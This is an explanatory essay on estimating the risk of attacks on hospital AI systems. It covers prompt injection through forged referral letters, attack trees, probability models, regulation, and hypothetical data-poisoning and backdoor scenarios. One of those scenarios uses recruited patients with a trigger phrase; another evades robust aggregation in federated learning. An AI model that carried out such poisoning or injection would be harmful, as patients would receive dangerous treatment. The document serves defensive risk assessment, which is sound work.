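A hospital that has tested its agent knows how often an attack succeeds once hostile text is in place. To estimate its risk, it also needs to know how likely anyone is to plant that text, how often staff or software would catch the resulting error, and how often a missed error would injure a patient.

### Why a success rate is not a risk

Most experiments start from the point where the attacker already has access. Lee and colleagues' own code inserted the hidden instructions, for example, and Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. An attack success rate is therefore a conditional probability, and the chance of a successful attack on a hospital is

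P(access) × P(success | access).

Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time but requires write access to a vendor's model files, which an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in a given year. Another succeeds 5% of the time but requires only a portal message, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone tries it that year. The chance of a successful attack that year is 0.009% for the first and 0.5% for the second, so the second is over 50 times as likely despite its lower success rate.

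Access depends on who the attacker is. According to Chang and colleagues, patients supply some of their own data, especially in telemedicine, while clinicians can query a model and control what goes into it. A cloud provider may control the training data or the model itself. Insurers have little access, so they would probably need an accomplice.

There is some evidence that insiders act dishonestly for money. Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over fraud that cost $1.6 billion. But the case involved health care fraud, so we can infer little from it about how many insiders would poison a model.

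### How an attack tree works

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Steps can be alternatives (OR), all required (AND), or all required in a set order ("sequential AND"). *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents such trees for a typical healthcare assistant that answers questions, looks up records and uses outside tools such as translators. The attacker's goals were to interfere with treatment, leak records, or block access to them.

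The analysis divides each path into preconditions, execution and impact. In the prompt injection path, the attacker first needs control over what reaches the model. The attacker could be a dishonest user, or could get that control by stealing a user's login or an access key, infecting a user's computer, or intercepting traffic. They then deliver the hostile text.

To score a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a similar flaw in public databases and borrow its rating from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The part of the rating that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit is

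E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

where the four factors reflect how close the attacker must be to the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. For alternatives, the tree takes the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest. For steps in order, it takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker.

The five ways to gain control score between 2.07 and 3.89, so this stage gets the highest score, 3.89. The injection and the whole path also get 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the impact on treatment and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10.

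The trees can show engineers where one control would block several paths, but the scores are poor at ranking the paths. The highest value the formula can produce is 3.89, and four of the five paths to the first goal reach it. Prompt injection and model tampering both score 7.5, for example. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that equal scores don't mean equal risks, and use the scores mainly to compare defences. These are their results for prompt injection:

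| Defences added | Exploitability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect against all five ways of gaining control | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Clean and restrict the text that reaches the model | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect against all five, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval doesn't improve the final score because the tree's score depends only on the hardest step, and getting past approval is rated no harder than gaining control. In practice, though, a second barrier usually reduces risk. Nagaraja and Bahsi also leave alarms, logs and audits out of the score because these don't make an attack harder, although they recognise that such measures limit the damage.

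The scored path also seems to require one of the five ways of gaining control even when the hostile text comes from outside. Someone who forges a referral letter needs none of them, so stronger logins would lower the score without preventing this attack.

A companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), instead multiplies likelihood by impact, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of risk.

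### One path with illustrative probabilities

A hospital can keep the tree and replace the scores with probabilities. Suppose someone sends the heart clinic a referral letter with a false kidney result, so that its agent will draft an order with a dangerous dose. The expected number of injuries per year is

λ × r × s × m × h,

where λ is the number of such letters per year and the other terms are the probabilities of the later steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented for illustration and don't come from any study. In each row, the last column shows how the result changes if only that step varies.

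| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Injuries per year across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted letters per year (λ) | 1 | 0.01 to 10 | 0.00003 to 0.03 |
| The agent reads the letter while drafting an order (r) | 50% | 25% to 75% | 0.0015 to 0.0045 |
| The agent drafts the wrong dose (s) | 30% | 10% to 60% | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Software and the clinician both miss it (m) | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.00075 to 0.0075 |
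| The wrong dose injures the patient (h) | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.0015 to 0.006 |

The best guesses give 0.003 injuries per year, or about one every 330 years. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of planted letters, whose range changes the result by a factor of 1,000. The range for missed errors changes it by a factor of 10, and the range for the attack success rate by a factor of 6. A perfect sandbox test would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

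Checking letters at random wouldn't narrow the first range much. If the hospital phoned the senders of 300 letters and found no forgeries, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were forged. If it receives 50,000 letters a year, up to about 500 of them could still be forgeries.

The hospital can compare some defences without knowing λ. A new check that reduces missed errors from 20% to 10% would halve the number of injuries from this attack, whether attackers plant one letter a year or a hundred.

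To decide whether the check is worth adding, the hospital only needs to know whether λ is above a certain threshold. Suppose the check causes 0.001 injuries per year by delaying some urgent treatment. It prevents 0.0015 injuries for each planted letter, so it does more good than harm if the hospital expects more than about two planted letters every three years.

An attacker may also have several routes to the same goal. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule would give the two routes the same score as one, so a hospital that uses probabilities should combine them instead of taking the highest.

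### Eight scenarios and their estimated delays

The harm from a planted letter may end with one patient, but a poisoned model keeps causing harm until someone notices. Abtahi and colleagues estimated how long that would take in eight hypothetical scenarios:

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Authors' confidence | Estimated time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology model | An insider adds 250 to 300 images so that the model misses pneumonia in certain groups | Medium | 6 to 12 months |
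| Clinical language model | An insider adds 100 to 200 dishonest ratings that favour certain drugs | Medium | 6 to 12 months |
| Operating-room scheduler | An insider adds fake feedback so that an agent favours certain providers | Medium | 3 to 6 months |
| Federated learning | One institution corrupts a shared cancer model | Medium | Over 1 year |
| Scripted patient visits | Recruits give false histories, which AI scribes record | Low | Over 1 year, or never |
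| Organ allocation | An insider alters 500 to 1,000 past transplant records | Low | 3 to 5 years |
| Crisis triage | An insider alters 300 to 500 records from past emergencies | Low | Over 1 year |
| Vendor's foundation model | An attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 samples during pretraining | Medium | Over 1 year |

None of the scenarios is rated high confidence, which would require direct support from health-related experiments. "Medium" means similar studies in other fields support the scenario, and "low" means it is an extrapolation with significant uncertainty.

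The detection times are expert estimates rather than measurements, because the scenarios don't describe real incidents. They also vary within the paper: for crisis triage, for example, the table of scenarios gives over a year, while the text suggests 6 to 12 months after the crisis.

These estimates matter because injuries accumulate until the problem is found. If a poisoned model injured 10 patients a month, it would injure 60 in six months and 600 in five years. A hospital that reviewed the model's decisions for each patient group every month might find the problem much sooner than one that waited for a national study.

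#### Scripted patient visits

In this scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people from one demographic group to see doctors over 12 to 18 months. They describe unusual heart symptoms, play them down, and use a trigger phrase. An AI scribe, which writes notes from the conversation, accurately records what they say. The hospital later trains its models on the notes, and the models learn to give such symptoms less weight in that group. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

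The attack doesn't require breaking into a computer. The recruits can't write their own diagnoses, but if they are healthy, their test results will usually be normal. The notes would then link the symptoms to harmless outcomes without anyone falsifying a result.

However, hundreds of people would have to keep the secret for over a year. The scribe might reword or omit the trigger phrase, and examples from real heart patients with similar symptoms would contradict the false ones. The paper also relies on its claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough, which is doubtful for a pattern this complex. A low confidence rating seems right.

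#### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a model together without sharing their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them.

Abtahi and colleagues give an example in which one of 50 institutions has 250 poisoned samples among its 20,000. These make up 1.25% of that institution's data but only 0.025% of the combined data from all 50. The institution has the best chance of finding the poisoned samples, but it may be the attacker. The server can't inspect the records.

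The server can use Byzantine-robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual changes, for example by taking the median instead of the average. But an attacker can get around this by keeping the malicious changes within the normal range. Abtahi and colleagues want the European Commission to require robust aggregation and adversarial testing in the European Health Data Space, a planned network for health data across the EU. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

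#### Organ allocation and the vendor's model

Abtahi and colleagues expect biased organ allocation to last a long time because the United States has only about 40,000 transplants a year and poor survival can take years to become apparent. They point out that a race-based formula for kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until 2022. This is good evidence that a biased rule can persist, but nobody had hidden the formula. A poisoned model might be harder to challenge because its bias would be hidden in its weights.

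The vendor scenario works only if the backdoor survives each hospital's fine-tuning, and the experiments described earlier had mixed results on this. Abtahi and colleagues also expect contracts to prevent hospitals from examining a vendor's model, but a hospital could try to change those terms before it signs.

### Does privacy law protect poisoners?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws (HIPAA in the US and the GDPR in the EU) make scripted visits especially hard to detect. A hospital can find the pattern only by comparing many patients' records, which these laws restrict without consent or a clear legal basis. Without that comparison, the hospital also lacks the evidence to make a legal case against the attacker.

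A hospital needs to compare patients to detect scripted visits, because each visit looks normal on its own. It has much less need to do so for other attacks. It can detect a swapped model file from its hash, and it can find an account that wrote 250 similar notes by comparing authors instead of patients. It can also test a finished model with invented cases.

HIPAA restricts comparisons less than the argument implies. A hospital may use its own patients' records without their authorisation for "health care operations", which include auditing and detecting fraud and abuse. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to review activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Abtahi and colleagues list approval by an ethics board among the conditions for using records, but that requirement applies to research, not routine auditing.

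The GDPR is stricter. It requires a hospital to have both a general legal basis for using personal data and a specific exception for health data. Consent is only one option, and Abtahi and colleagues themselves cite the provisions on legitimate interests and public health. Public hospitals generally can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, and the public health exception needs a basis in EU or national law, so what the law allows may vary between countries. But the GDPR also requires organisations to protect personal data and regularly test their security measures.

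Abtahi and colleagues also say that automated pattern analysis with significant effects on people requires explicit consent. They cite Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Software that flags a group of visits for a person to investigate would not normally make such a decision.

Neither law requires a hospital to prove an attack before monitoring its own systems, so the hospital can gather evidence as part of routine security work. This is harder when several hospitals need to combine their records. They may need formal agreements, and removing names and dates to protect patients could also remove the details that link the visits.

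Abtahi and colleagues add that laws against discrimination stop hospitals from turning away suspicious patients. But a hospital could treat everyone and leave suspicious visits out of its training data. It would then need to check that it had not excluded many genuine patients from one group.

They eventually concede that the difficulties are operational and not "insurmountable legal barriers". They still claim that most hospitals avoid large-scale searches for unusual patterns for fear of breaking the rules. If so, this caution may do more than the law itself to keep an attacker from being detected.

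### What regulators require

#### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its device rules apply mainly to manufacturers and generally don't cover administrative software, such as billing tools.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix security flaws and to supply a software bill of materials. It does not specifically require a test for data poisoning, and the bill of materials need not include training datasets.

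FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes data poisoning among the threats to AI devices, along with model theft, inputs designed to cause errors, and data leaks. However, guidance contains recommendations, so even the final version would not make poisoning tests mandatory.

FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes the final version of the guidance on its "B-list" of documents the agency intends to publish if it has the resources. Two days after that fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was a priority for the following year. This suggests that the draft has not been finalized, though the new priority could be a different document.

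In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the paper's approach would assess a device's risk by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Manufacturers would test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in realistic clinical conditions. Agents would need extra tests on multi-step tasks.

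The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the monitoring may need to include the underlying foundation model. Such monitoring could help catch a bad vendor update, though probably not a backdoor with a rare trigger. The FDA's paper is open for comment until 19 October 2026 and sets no requirements.

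#### The European Union

Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022), in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, noted that Article 15 of the proposed EU AI Act addressed cybersecurity directly, while other product laws might leave it to guidance. The final version of Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components used in training), inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but hostile text in a letter could count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

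Abtahi and colleagues say that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is right in that Article 15 doesn't prescribe a poisoning test, but the Act does require manufacturers to test high-risk systems in general. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately do adversarial testing, but this duty concerns large-scale risks rather than errors in a single hospital, such as a wrong dose in its discharge notes.

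An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

| Rule or document | Status in October 2026 | Attacks it covers | Is a poisoning test mandatory? |
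|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | In force | Security flaws in connected devices generally | No |
| FDA draft of January 2025 | Apparently still a draft | Data poisoning, model theft, inputs designed to cause errors, data leaks | No, it only makes recommendations |
| FDA discussion paper | Open for comment | Discusses foundation models and agents without setting rules | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Data and model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality | No specific test, but protective measures will be mandatory where appropriate |

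A hospital that wants a vendor to test for poisoning will usually have to ask for it in the contract. Mintz advises device manufacturers to use contracts and technical controls to manage the risks of other companies' foundation models, and a hospital could ask its vendor for evidence of these measures.
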